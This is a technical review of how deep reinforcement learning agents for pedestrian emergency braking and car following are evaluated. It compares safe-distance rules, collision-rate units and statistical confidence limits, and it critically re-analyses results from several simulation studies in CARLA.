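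Time spent below a safe distance can make a crash look better than a harmless habit of following slightly too closely. Suppose the safe distance is 2 s of travel. A car that drives into a stationary lorry at 20 m/s without braking spends only 2 s below its safe distance of 40 m. A car that follows another at a steady 10 m/s with a gap of 19 m is below its safe distance of 20 m throughout a 30 s episode, so its figure is 15 times worse. One remedy is to add up the shortfall over time, so that the figure reflects both its size and its duration. The review describes this for TTC, but it also works for distance.

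None of these measures gives the probability of a crash. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that they rely on preset assumptions about motion and are not calibrated against observed collisions. Halving the time an agent spends below a safe distance therefore does not necessarily halve its crash risk.

### False braking and jerk

An agent that brakes for everything will seldom crash, so a collision rate means little without a false-braking rate. To measure false braking, researchers have to decide which episodes are harmless and how much braking in them counts as false. Chae and colleagues count only unnecessary stops. They report none, but don't give the number of runs.

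Even a low false-braking rate can be a nuisance, because harmless encounters are common. A car that passes 100 people on the pavement a day and brakes for one in 1,000 of them will brake needlessly about once every ten days.

Jerk figures depend on the simulator's time step. The same jump to full braking gives 98 m/s³ with steps of 0.1 s and 196 m/s³ with steps of 0.05 s, although the braking would feel much the same. The Lund reward squares jerk, which makes the second figure four times the first. An agent that never brakes produces no jerk, so the measure is useful only for comparing agents that avoid crashes about equally well.

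### Two rules for a safe distance

The two-second rule sets the safe distance at two seconds of travel at the car's current speed. Hafidi and colleagues use it in the Salento study with a minimum of 5 m:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max(5,\ 2v)$$

With $v$ in m/s, the distance comes out in metres. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) it is 20 m.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a different rule. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It asks how far back a car must be to avoid hitting the one in front if that car suddenly brakes hard:

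$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

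Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

1. During the response time the rear car covers $10 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 5.25$ m and speeds up to 11 m/s.
2. It then needs $11^2/(2 \times 6) = 10.1$ m to stop.
3. The front car stops in $10^2/(2 \times 8) = 6.25$ m.
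4. The safe distance is $5.25 + 10.1 - 6.25 = 9.1$ m.

This is less than half the two-second distance. An agent that follows 12 m behind at this speed is always below the safe distance under the first rule and never below it under the second.

The two-second rule is not always the more cautious one, because it leaves out the front car's speed. The table uses the same assumptions about response and braking.

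| Rear car | Front car | Two-second rule | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m | 9 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 60 m | 39 m |
| 20 m/s | Stationary | 40 m | 47 m |

RSS includes a proof that the rear car will never hit the front car from behind if it starts its response as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. The proof does not cover cases where the front car brakes harder than $b_f$ or the rear car cannot brake as hard as $b_r$. Raising the response time from 0.5 s to 1 s increases the safe distance at 10 m/s from 9.1 to 16.8 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the response time and braking limits, because cautious values make a car so defensive that it holds up traffic, while lenient ones leave more real situations outside the proof.

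The two-second rule doesn't need the four assumed values that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does, so it is easy to apply but hard to justify for a particular car. Researchers who report how long a car spent below a safe distance should therefore state the formula they used and, for RSS, all four values.

### Per episode, per second or per emergency

The same performance can look good or bad depending on the unit used to report collisions. Suppose an agent follows another car in 1,000 test episodes of 30 s each. The lead car brakes hard in only 20 episodes, and the agent crashes in 5 of those and in no others. Its collision rate is 0.5% across all episodes but 25% across those with hard braking.

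| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Per episode | 0.5% end in a crash |
| Per second driven | One crash in 6,000 s, or 100 minutes |
| Per dangerous encounter | 25% end in a crash |

Only the last figure measures how well the agent handles emergencies. The other two improve if the researcher adds uneventful driving. Measuring failures by time also makes brief ones look smaller. In the Salento tests, the agent was below the safe distance for 0.9 s of 30,000 s, or 0.003% of the time, but it failed in one of 1,000 episodes, or 0.1%.

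### Crashes that no braking could prevent

Even the rate per dangerous encounter depends on how difficult the encounters are. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, no controller can stop in time. A collision rate therefore needs a floor, the share of test episodes in which a crash was unavoidable. The car can stop in time only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + m \;\le\; (\text{TTC} - t_d)\,v$$

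Here $v$ is the car's speed when the pedestrian steps out, $a$ is its strongest deceleration, $m$ is the margin it must leave, and $t_d$ is the delay before the brakes act. The left side is the distance the car needs, and the right side is the distance it still has after the delay.

Suppose a test draws speeds evenly between 10 and 60 km/h, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay, with a margin of 1 m. If the pedestrian steps out at a TTC of 1.2 s, the car can stop in time only from speeds up to about 47 km/h, so a collision is unavoidable in about a quarter of the encounters. An agent that crashes in 27% of all encounters is then close to perfect, since it fails in fewer than 3% of those it could have survived. At a TTC of 2 s, the car can stop from every speed in the range. A collision rate of 5% would be much worse in that test, because every crash was avoidable.

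The floor given by the formula is approximate. A fast pedestrian may get clear before a car that cannot stop arrives, so some encounters that fail the condition end without a crash. An agent can also do better than the floor by slowing down before the pedestrian moves, so that it is moving more slowly when the emergency begins. It will sometimes slow for somebody who was never going to cross, which is another reason to report false braking alongside collisions. Chae and colleagues attribute all of their test crashes to high starting speeds, and the condition can be used to check that claim.

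### What a clean record rules out

A collision rate from a test is an estimate, and a small number of crashes makes it a rough one. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give a formula for tests without any failure:

$$C = 1 - R^n$$

$R$ is the chance of getting through one trial without a failure, $n$ is the number of trials and $C$ is the confidence that the true reliability is at least $R$. For $n = 10{,}000$ crash-free trials and $C = 95\%$, $R$ is 99.97%. An agent that crashes in 0.03% of encounters has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 without a crash. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible crash rate after $n$ crash-free trials is approximately $3/n$.

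A more general version of the formula covers tests with some failures. The table gives the highest true rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence. A one-sided limit allows a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. A two-sided interval also has a lower end and allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is higher.

| Test result | One-sided limit | Upper end of two-sided interval |
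|---|---|---|
| No crash in 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| One crash in 1,000 | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| No crash in 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% |

If an agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes, its true collision rate could be more than five times the measured 0.1%. If a second agent had no crashes in 1,000 episodes, that difference would not be evidence that it was safer. A researcher would need about 23,500 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Simulated episodes take little compute, so it is reasonable to ask for that many.

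The limits hold only if the trials are independent, so 10,000 identical runs in a simulator without noise count as one trial. They also apply only to the network tested. Training again from a different random start produces another network with its own crash rate, which more test episodes with the first network do not measure.

### From encounters to kilometres

Sampling error is the easier problem, because more episodes reduce it. No number of episodes will turn a simulated collision rate into crashes per kilometre of real driving. That calculation needs to know how often each kind of encounter happens:

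$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

$p_i$ is the agent's collision rate in encounters of type $i$, and $f_i$ is the number of such encounters per kilometre on real roads. A simulator can estimate $p_i$ but not $f_i$. Suppose an agent crashes in 1% of encounters in which a pedestrian steps out at a TTC of 1.5 s. If a car has one such encounter every 10,000 km, the agent will crash once per million kilometres, but if it has one every million kilometres, the agent will crash once per 100 million. Feng, Sun and colleagues could estimate a crash rate from their hostile simulated traffic because they had real-road frequencies for the encounters.

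Testing on real roads exposes vehicles to situations as often as they really occur, but it requires very long distances. The US has 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Using the formula above, Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the vehicles' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

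Less severe outcomes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes less driving. By the same formula, a system would have to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. An emergency-braking system would also need a different benchmark, since it acts only after a human driver has failed to.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes another method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair for estimates in the billions of miles, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula for trials without failure.

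Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that a fleet can lower its crash rate by driving easy miles on empty roads, without getting any better at handling emergencies. They add that any change to the software that makes driving decisions means counting miles from zero again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault. Retraining a deep Q-network can change every weight in it, so road miles driven with the old version would be weak evidence of the new version's safety.

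## How well do the agents avoid pedestrians?

In simulation, a deep Q-network can stop for pedestrians almost perfectly if the simulator gives it their position with only slight noise and they step out at least 1.5 s ahead of the car. Agents that have to find the pedestrian in a camera image do worse, in one case much worse. The studies define collisions differently and use different baselines, so their collision rates are seldom directly comparable.

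### The Hanyang results

Chae and colleagues tested the agent in 10,000 runs at each time-to-collision (TTC) value, with starting speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. It had no collisions with crossing pedestrians at the 13 TTC values from 1.5 to 3.9 s, a total of 130,000 runs. The collision rate was 0.74% at 1.3 s, 18.85% at 1.1 s and 61.29% at 0.9 s, all of which were outside the agent's training range.

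The tests without collisions left the agent some time to spare. At 60 km/h and a TTC of 1.5 s, the car is 25 m from the pedestrian and needs about 17 m to stop, including the 3 m margin inside which the test counts a collision. The agent could brake almost half a second late and still avoid a collision. At 10 km/h it could brake less than 0.3 s late, because the car starts so close to the 3 m line.

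The agents' record of avoiding pedestrians also depends on strong simulated brakes. If the car slowed at 8 m/s² after a 0.3 s lag, it would stop past the line in about 4% of the encounters at 1.5 s, whatever the controller did.

The simulated Euro NCAP runs were easier. The pedestrian set off at a TTC of 4 s, when a car at 60 km/h is still 67 m away, and none of the 18 runs ended in a collision. However, the near-side pedestrian walked at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), slower than the training minimum of 2 m/s. Chae and colleagues score each run from 1 to 3, with the highest scores between 35 and 45 km/h. The scores probably reflect the points available at each speed, since they are the same for both directions and every run avoided a collision.

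### Were the remaining crashes unavoidable?

Chae and colleagues concluded from the braking records that the remaining crashes were unavoidable, because the car was going too fast to stop even with full braking. A rough way to test this is to apply the condition for stopping in time, with braking at 9.8 m/s² and the 3 m margin. The delay is the time from the pedestrian's first movement to full braking. For an agent that waits for the pedestrian to move, it is at least one 0.1 s step, because the movement only shows up in the next position reading. The table gives the share of speeds between 10 and 60 km/h at which the condition fails.

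| TTC | Measured collision rate | Unavoidable with no delay | Unavoidable with a 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 61.29% | 37% | 76% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% | 3% | 12% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% | 0% | 0.5% |

If the pedestrian steps out when the car is 0.9 s away and braking starts without delay, the car can stop at least 3 m from them only from speeds between 16 and 47 km/h. A faster car has too little room to brake, and a slower one starts too close to the 3 m limit. At 10 km/h, the car is 2.5 m from the pedestrian when they step out, so no controller could keep it 3 m away.

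The calculation broadly supports the claim. Delays of 0.07 s, 0.13 s and 0.11 s reproduce the measured rates at 0.9 s, 1.1 s and 1.3 s, respectively. All three delays are close to the length of one decision step, so the crashes could have happened even if the agent had made no serious mistakes.

High speed cannot explain all the crashes, though. At 1.3 s, a car at 60 km/h has 21.7 m and needs 18.8 m to stop, including one step of delay and the 3 m margin. Only cars travelling at barely more than 10 km/h fail to stop in time, and they end up a few centimetres inside the margin, where they would hurt nobody. Such cars may account for some or all of the 74 crashes at 1.3 s, depending on how the simulator measures the 3 m. If it uses the straight-line distance to a pedestrian who is still near the kerb, the slow cars would pass the test, and the 74 crashes would have to come from the agent or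 from a brake lag of about 0.27 s.

At 0.9 s, the agent did better than a controller that waits for the pedestrian to move and brakes fully one step later, possibly because it slowed down in advance. The car needs 18.8 m to stop from 60 km/h and has only 15 m, but it needs 14.2 m if it has already slowed to 50 km/h when the pedestrian steps out. One second of the lightest braking is enough to slow it that much. An agent that did this would also slow down for pedestrians who never cross, but the reported results would not show it because Chae and colleagues count only unnecessary stops.

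The results at 1.1 s are the most doubtful. If the delay was 0.1 s, about 670 of the 1,885 crashes were avoidable, but if it was 0.13 s, none were. The agent's full braking does not show whether a crash was avoidable, because a car that starts braking 0.1 s late also brakes fully until the end. The researchers could have replayed each crash with full braking from the moment the pedestrian moved and counted how many still happened. Readers can't do an equivalent check because the crashes aren't broken down by speed.

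### Braking from camera images

Castania gave the agent a harder task in the Turin thesis. The agent, a dueling double DQN, received only four camera frames of 50 by 50 pixels, so it also had to estimate the car's speed from them. Every 0.07 s it chose between full braking and doing nothing. The car's speed ranged from 20 to 60 km/h and the TTC from 1 to 4 s.

In 1,000 test episodes, the agent succeeded in 83.9% and collided in 15.6%. In the remaining 0.5%, a simulator fault took the car off the road. The success rate overstates how well the agent avoids pedestrians, because the pedestrian stayed on the pavement in 483 episodes, and an agent that never braked would have succeeded in all of those. The agent collided in 156 (30.2%) of the 517 episodes in which the pedestrian crossed. Castania concluded that the agent would not pass the Euro NCAP test, because it had collisions even at the longest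 TTC.

Castania reports the results by TTC as percentages of all episodes. The table converts them to counts of episodes in which the pedestrian crossed.

| TTC | Collisions | Episodes with a crossing pedestrian | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.25 s | 65 | 70 | 93% |
| 1.5–1.75 s | 48 | 93 | 52% |
| 2.0–2.25 s | 17 | 67 | 25% |
| 2.5–3.75 s | 17 | 243 | 7% |
| 4.0 s | 9 | 44 | 20% |

The collision rate with crossing pedestrians also rose with speed, from 13% at 20 km/h to 61% at 60 km/h. Hiding a child behind parked cars made surprisingly little difference. The agent collided in 32% of those crossings, compared with 32% for an adult running from the far side and 27% for an adult walking from the near side.

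The car could have stopped in time to avoid these crashes. Castania chose one that stops from 60 km/h in about 12 m in the simulator, which implies a deceleration of 11.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. Even at a TTC of 1 s, the agent had 16.7 m to stop in, so it could have waited almost 0.3 s, or four decisions, before braking.

The collision rates at the shortest and longest TTCs are hard to interpret. The near-side pedestrian starts 3.5 m from the centre of the lane and walks at 5 km/h, so they enter the path of a car 1.7 m wide after about 1.9 s and leave it after about 3.1 s. If they set off when the agent takes over, as the thesis implies, a car that ignored them would pass before they reached its path at a TTC of 1 s, and after they had left it at 4 s. But the collision rate was highest at 1 s and rose again at 4 s. Castania counts hitting any object as a collision,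 and the listed ways for a run to end don't include getting past a crossing pedestrian. Some of the recorded collisions may therefore have been with something further down the road, or the pedestrian may have moved at a different time from the one described. Between 2 and 3 s, where the paths roughly meet, the agent collided in 26 of 203 crossings, or 13%.

### Why the two agents differ so much

At a TTC of 1.5 s, the Hanyang agent had no collisions in 10,000 runs, while the Turin agent collided in 29 of 45. The agents and the tests differed in several ways.

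| | Hanyang agent | Turin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Car's speed and pedestrian's position, with slight noise | Four 50 × 50 pixel frames |
| Braking | 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s², or none | Full or none |
| Takes control | When the pedestrian is 5 s ahead | When the TTC reaches the value under test |
| Collision | Passing a line 3 m from a crossing pedestrian | Contact with any object |
| Training | Reward settled after about 2,000 episodes | 2,000 episodes, about 20 hours |

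The largest difference between the Turin and Hanyang agents is probably their input. The Turin camera has a 110° field of view, and Castania shrank its images from 640 by 480 pixels to 50 by 50. At that resolution, a person half a metre wide and 20 m away is less than half a pixel wide and about two pixels tall. If that person walks across the road at 5 km/h, they move a quarter of a pixel in the 0.21 s between the first and last frames. The Hanyang agent received the same movement as a 0.3 m change in a coordinate. The Turin agent may therefore have very little evidence that anyone has stepped out when the car needs to start braking.

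The images cannot be the whole explanation, however. Castania trained a second agent on the same kind of images and let it steer as well as brake. It had no collisions at a TTC of 4 s and collided in 14.9% of all crossings, about half the braking agent's rate. Castania judged that it would pass the Euro NCAP test. Steering helps when a car is too close to stop but can still swerve into a free lane. It does not easily explain the difference at 4 s, when braking is enough. The second agent also had a different reward, a learning rate ten times smaller, and random exploration spread over all 2,000 episodes, while the braking agent's exploration reached its minimum after 1,000. Some of the gain credited to steering may come from these changes.

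Having one brake level instead of four probably did the Turin agent little harm. It could still stop the car as quickly as the brakes allowed, and could reduce the average force by switching them on and off. It could not brake gently as a precaution, but it had little chance to do so, because it took control only when the emergency began. The Hanyang agent, by contrast, had between 1 and 4.1 s to watch the pedestrian and slow down before they moved.

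The two agents trained for a similar number of episodes, but the Turin agent had to learn to interpret images as well as when to brake. Its network took in 10,000 pixel values at each decision, compared with 15 numbers for the Hanyang network. Castania blames both too little training and settings that nobody had tuned systematically. The training reward had already levelled off after 1,500 episodes, at 60 to 75 points out of a possible 100, so more episodes with the same settings might not have helped much.

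### Hidden crossings and crowds

Camera-based agents can do considerably better when they have more detailed images and help interpreting them. Asodia and colleagues used frames of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 20 times as many pixels as the Turin frames. The software that labels objects for their reward also helps the agent interpret the images. The agent, trained with PPO, can set the throttle or brake to any value in a range.

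In every test, a pedestrian steps onto a partly or completely hidden crossing as the car approaches. The scene contains 10, 25 or 50 pedestrians. In the busiest version, 40% run at 6 km/h and 40% cross unexpectedly.

The researchers compared agents that received image features, a symbolic description of the scene, or both. The image features emphasised the areas around people and vehicles. The symbolic description was a list of 2,048 numbers that encoded what each object was, where it was and what was next to it. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each combination of traffic and visibility. The ranges in the table cover the two levels of visibility.

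| Input to the agent | Collisions, 10 pedestrians | 25 pedestrians | 50 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, combined by addition | 1% | 3–5% | 3–5% |
| Both, combined by multiplication | 2% | 3% | 4–5% |
| Image features only | 2–4% | 3–6% | 12–14% |
| Symbolic description only | 13% | 23–24% | 30–33% |

The agent did poorly with the symbolic description alone, but combining it with image features helped when the street was crowded. With 50 pedestrians, the agent with both inputs crashed in 8 of 200 episodes and the one with only image features in 26 of 200, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two ways of combining the inputs did about equally well, with 18 and 19 crashes in 600 episodes. Multiplying them made the car stop farther away, at 4.9 to 5.9 m on average instead of 3.2 to 4.2 m, which Asodia and colleagues consider overcautious.

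The researchers also trained an agent with an earlier reward function, which adjusted its weights using a set of risk factors. This agent crashed in 2–3% of episodes with 10 pedestrians and 9–11% with 50. Every baseline is therefore a variant of the researchers' own system. They did not include a conventional emergency-braking rule, which could have run on the same labelled images.

The best agent crashed in 7 of 300 episodes when the parked vehicle hid part of the crossing and in 11 of 300 when it hid all of it, a small difference that could easily be chance. One explanation for the similar results is that the danger was predictable. Every test included a crossing, a parked vehicle and somebody who stepped out, so an agent could do well by slowing down whenever it saw a half-hidden crossing. That would be sensible on a real road too, but the tests do not show how the agent would behave at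 a hidden crossing that nobody uses. The researchers measured false braking but report it only on a normalised scale, so the number of needless stops is unclear.

### Results that depend on the baseline

Some studies compare the agent with another method. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network*, trained several deep Q-network variants to drive through a crowded junction without traffic lights. The agents avoided collisions in about 100% of episodes, compared with fewer than 40% for a standard rule-based method. This shows that the agents learned to handle a crowd. But the rule-based method had collisions in most episodes, so beating it offers little guidance on how the agents would compare with a well-designed emergency brake.

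Rafiei, Fasakhodi and Hajati (2022), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a deep Q-network in CARLA. Their formulation includes the pedestrian's crossing angle and a graded measure of risk. They report about 64% fewer collisions with pedestrians, depending on the environment, and present the method as a form of early warning.

A relative reduction like this is informative only alongside the original collision rate. If the car hit 50% of pedestrians without the agent, a 64% reduction still leaves it hitting 18%, which is worse than the Turin agent's overall 15.6%, a rate that would be higher without the standing pedestrians. If it hit 2%, the same reduction leaves about 0.7%. The number of runs also matters, because a fall from 11 collisions to 4 is a 64% reduction that could be partly luck.

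### Choosing whom to protect

When a collision is unavoidable, a controller that can steer may have some choice about what the car hits. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a deep Q-network for such cases in CARLA. It chooses among nine actions that combine braking, accelerating and steering, so it controls more than an emergency braking system does. Its inputs include the distance, relative speed and type of each nearby object.

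The reward contains four weighted terms. The largest penalties are for collisions likely to cause serious or fatal injury, and they increase with impact speed and the vulnerability of the person hit. The agent is also penalised for manoeuvres that could hurt its passengers and for damage to vehicles, and it receives a small reward for progress along its route. These penalties resemble the injury-based ones of Porav and Newman, but also depend on the type of road user.

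The researchers tested three situations:

- At a junction where the traffic lights had failed, the agent slowed down and checked for cross-traffic. If it could not avoid a crash, it tended to hit the side of another vehicle instead of a pedestrian or cyclist.
- When a cyclist swerved into its lane, it usually braked and steered away. It did not avoid every collision, but it hit the cyclist at a lower speed and caused fewer injuries than an agent trained mainly for efficiency.
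- When a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, it braked hard in most trials and tried to steer around the child. A baseline agent trained mainly to make progress reacted later and hit the child faster. The agent responded too slowly in a few trials in which it was already committed to another manoeuvre, such as overtaking.

Vakili and colleagues list collision rates, impact speeds and jerk among their measures but report the outcomes only in words, so the reader cannot tell how often the agent hit the child. The baselines are also weak, because an agent rewarded mainly for progress has little reason to brake. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the car detected every pedestrian and measured distances and speeds accurately.

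Only the junction presents much of a moral choice. With the child and the cyclist, an ordinary collision-avoidance system would also try to brake and steer away, so a lower impact speed there is evidence of good emergency driving. At the junction, the agent's preference for hitting a vehicle follows from the weights the designers chose. Different weights would have produced a different preference, and there was no way to tell from training which was right. Vakili and colleagues warn against treating the result as a solution to moral decision-making.

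The agent's caution also created risks that the tests did not score. It sometimes braked abruptly for the cyclist, which could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic. It might also stop in the middle of a junction, where other drivers would not expect it.

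## How well do the agents keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead?

A pedestrian can step out without warning, but the danger from a vehicle ahead depends largely on how closely the ego vehicle has been following it. Suppose both are travelling at speed $v$ when the lead vehicle brakes to a stop. If the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the lead vehicle, the smallest safe gap is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance without any acceleration during the delay:

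$$d_{\text{needed}} = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{lead}}}\right)$$

Here $t_d$ is the time from when the lead vehicle starts to brake until the ego vehicle reaches full braking, and $a_{\text{ego}}$ and $a_{\text{lead}}$ are the two vehicles' decelerations. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the second term is zero, and the ego vehicle needs only the distance it covers during the delay. The table gives that distance for brake lags of 0.3 s and 1.17 s. The longer lag is the median time production cars took to reach full braking in Taylor's pedestrian tests.

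| Speed | Gap needed with a 0.3 s delay | Gap needed with a 1.17 s delay | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 9.8 m | 16.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 16.3 m | 27.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 32.5 m | 55.6 m |

The ego vehicle needs a larger gap if its brakes are weaker than the lead vehicle's. If it can brake at 6 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 8 m/s², it needs another 1.4 m at 30 km/h and another 16 m at 100 km/h. With a smaller gap, it will crash however well its controller brakes, although braking still reduces the impact speed.

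Conventional emergency braking must work with whatever gap the driver has left. In most DQN studies of car following, the agent controls the accelerator as well as the brakes, so it chooses its own gap. This is closer to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to hold a set distance. An agent that keeps a safe gap avoids creating emergencies, but it may still respond badly if it takes over from a driver who is 10 m behind a lorry at 100 km/h.

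### The Salento agent's inputs and reward

Hafidi and colleagues trained their agent in CARLA for the Salento study, the most detailed of these. The agent has five inputs: the car's speed, the current pedal command, the distance to the lead vehicle, the relative speed of the two, and a flag that is 1 when the driver is drowsy. Unlike the Hanyang agent, it needs only the latest reading, because radar measures relative speed directly.

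None of the five inputs gives the lead vehicle's deceleration. Half a second after the lead vehicle starts to brake at 8 m/s², the gap has shrunk by only 1 m, but the closing speed has reached 4 m/s. The agent therefore has to recognise hard braking mainly from the closing speed.

The radar returns up to 1,000 points a second, some of them noise or reflections. A clustering program groups nearby points and discards isolated ones, and the agent receives the average of the clusters' centres. This works for a single lead vehicle. But with the formula as printed, a lead vehicle at 20 m and another car at 60 m would average out at 40 m, where there is nothing. A car cutting in at 10 m would also appear farther away than it is while the radar still detected the vehicle beyond it.

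The agent's six pedal commands include no partial throttle, so it can hold a steady speed only by alternating between full acceleration and the other commands.

The reward has five parts. The agent loses points for a collision, for a sudden change in brake pressure and for a gap below the minimum set by the two-second rule. It gains points for braking smoothly and for keeping the gap between that minimum and 10 m above it. At 36 km/h the rewarded range is 20 to 30 m. Without the upper limit, the agent could fall far behind or never set off.

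### Drowsiness as a delay

Hafidi and colleagues wanted the braking to adapt to a drowsy driver, so they trained a small neural network to detect drowsiness from the heart's electrical signal. The training recordings came from ten partly sleep-deprived volunteers who drove in a simulator and pressed a button whenever they felt drowsy. The network classifies each two-minute window of signal as drowsy or alert from the variation in the time between heartbeats. It classified 92% of 158 test windows correctly, missing 10 of the 79 drowsy windows and raising a false alarm in 2 of the 79 alert ones.

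Drowsy windows would be much rarer in ordinary driving. If one window in 50 were drowsy, 5,000 windows would produce about 87 correct alarms and 124 false ones.

When the network detects drowsiness, the simulator delays the agent's commands by 0.5 s to imitate a driver who reacts slowly. Hafidi and colleagues chose the shortest delay they found in the literature on sleep loss. The set-up is a little odd because the agent works the pedals itself, so a sleepy driver would not slow its braking. It makes more sense as a test of whether an agent can handle slow brakes when it receives a signal that they are slow.

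The test is also easier than the real problem. The network's own output triggers the delay, so the agent always has a signal when its commands will be late. A real drowsy driver would react slowly even if the network failed to detect the drowsiness, but in the simulation, undetected drowsiness had no effect on the car.

### One failure in 1,000 scenarios

Hafidi and colleagues tested the trained agent in 1,000 random 30-second scenarios with varying throttle settings and starting gaps, and it completed 999 of them. To isolate the effect of drowsiness, they also compared identical scenarios run with and without the delay.

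| | Alert | Drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 22.90 m | 22.89 m |
| Average brake pressure (1 = full) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Time below the safe distance | None | 0.9 s |
| Duration of the acceleration phase | Baseline | 24.6% longer |

The abstract gives a success rate of 99.99%, but one failure in 1,000 is a success rate of 99.9%. The higher figure may come from the share of time spent at a safe distance, which was 99.997% (all but 0.9 s of 30,000 s).

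The failed run is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Runs end early only after a collision, so the failure was presumably a crash. A car that holds its speed takes at least 2 s to cover its own two-second distance, and longer if the vehicle ahead is moving, so a crash alone would normally add more than 0.9 s of unsafe time. Hafidi and colleagues also report no collisions when the commands were delayed and no unsafe time when they were not, so neither group appears to include a crash. These figures most likely leave out the failed run, as one of the plots does by covering only 999 episodes.

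An average gap of 22.9 m falls in the rewarded range only at speeds between about 23 and 41 km/h, so the agent probably drove at town speeds. Its results provide little evidence about motorway driving.

At those speeds, 22.9 m is 2.0 to 3.5 s of travel. If the lead vehicle made an emergency stop and the agent could brake equally hard, the agent would have at least 2 s to reach full braking. A command delay of 0.5 s and a brake lag of 0.3 s would leave at least 1.2 s for the decision. The agent could therefore avoid a collision if it recognised the stop in that time and braked fully. Most of the protection would come from the gap, which the designers set in the reward.

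The agent kept almost the same gap whether or not its commands were delayed. A careful driver who expected to react half a second late would stay 3 to 6 m farther back at these speeds. The reward gave the agent little reason to do this, because the rewarded range was the same in both cases. The agent compensated by braking slightly harder instead.

### What the Salento comparisons leave out

The combined double and dueling agent received a much higher average reward in training than the plain, double and dueling networks. Its minimum reward reached about 500 by episode 500, while those of the plain and double networks stayed near −500. But only the combined agent was run through the 1,000-scenario test, so the crash rates of the others are unknown. The plain network might also have done as well with more training.

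The number of steps that the replay memory must hold before training begins is probably misprinted, and anyone repeating the experiment would need the correct figure. The paper gives it as a million, yet the combined agent's reward rose fastest between episodes 100 and 200. To store a million steps in 200 episodes of 30 s, the agent would have had to make about 170 decisions a second. At that rate, with the study's discount factor of 0.9, a reward would lose about two-thirds of its weight within 0.06 s, far too soon for the agent to plan a stop.

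The study did not compare the agents with a conventional controller. With one lead vehicle that never does anything sudden, a short hand-written rule might do nearly as well by accelerating when the gap is too long and coasting or braking when it is too short. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 99.9% is due to good learning and how much to an easy task.

Hafidi and colleagues acknowledge that a single lead vehicle with fixed speed profiles limits what the agent experienced. They list sudden cut-ins, lane changes and interactions with other drivers as missing. The agent also did not encounter dense traffic or hard braking by the lead vehicle. Euro NCAP's test with a braking lead car starts at a headway of 1.0 s, half the shortest headway for which the Salento agent earns a reward. The agent would normally avoid such a short headway, but a car that cuts in can suddenly create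 one.

### The Dublin cruise controller

*A DRL-based Adaptive Cruise Control model for safe and efficient car following* (2022), a master's dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, used double DQN for a similar task in CARLA. The agent receives data from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It gains 1 point when it keeps its distance, loses 1 point when it doesn't, and loses 200 points for a collision.

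The safe distance is 10 m at every speed. A car covers that distance in 2 s at 18 km/h, but in only 0.7 s at 50 km/h and 0.4 s at 100 km/h. With the 1.17 s delay in the first table, 10 m would be too short for a sudden stop above about 31 km/h, so an agent that followed its reward perfectly could still be unable to avoid a crash.

The agent also has no brake action. It can only set the throttle to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, so the most it can do to slow down is reduce the throttle to 0.3. This may be enough to follow a car in steady traffic, but not for emergency braking.

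Training ran for 3,000 episodes of 10 s and took just over two days on a computer with 8 GB of memory and no graphics processor. The computer's memory kept filling up, so the author emptied the replay memory every 1,000 steps. This also erased every stored crash, the kind of experience that Chae and colleagues built a separate memory to preserve.

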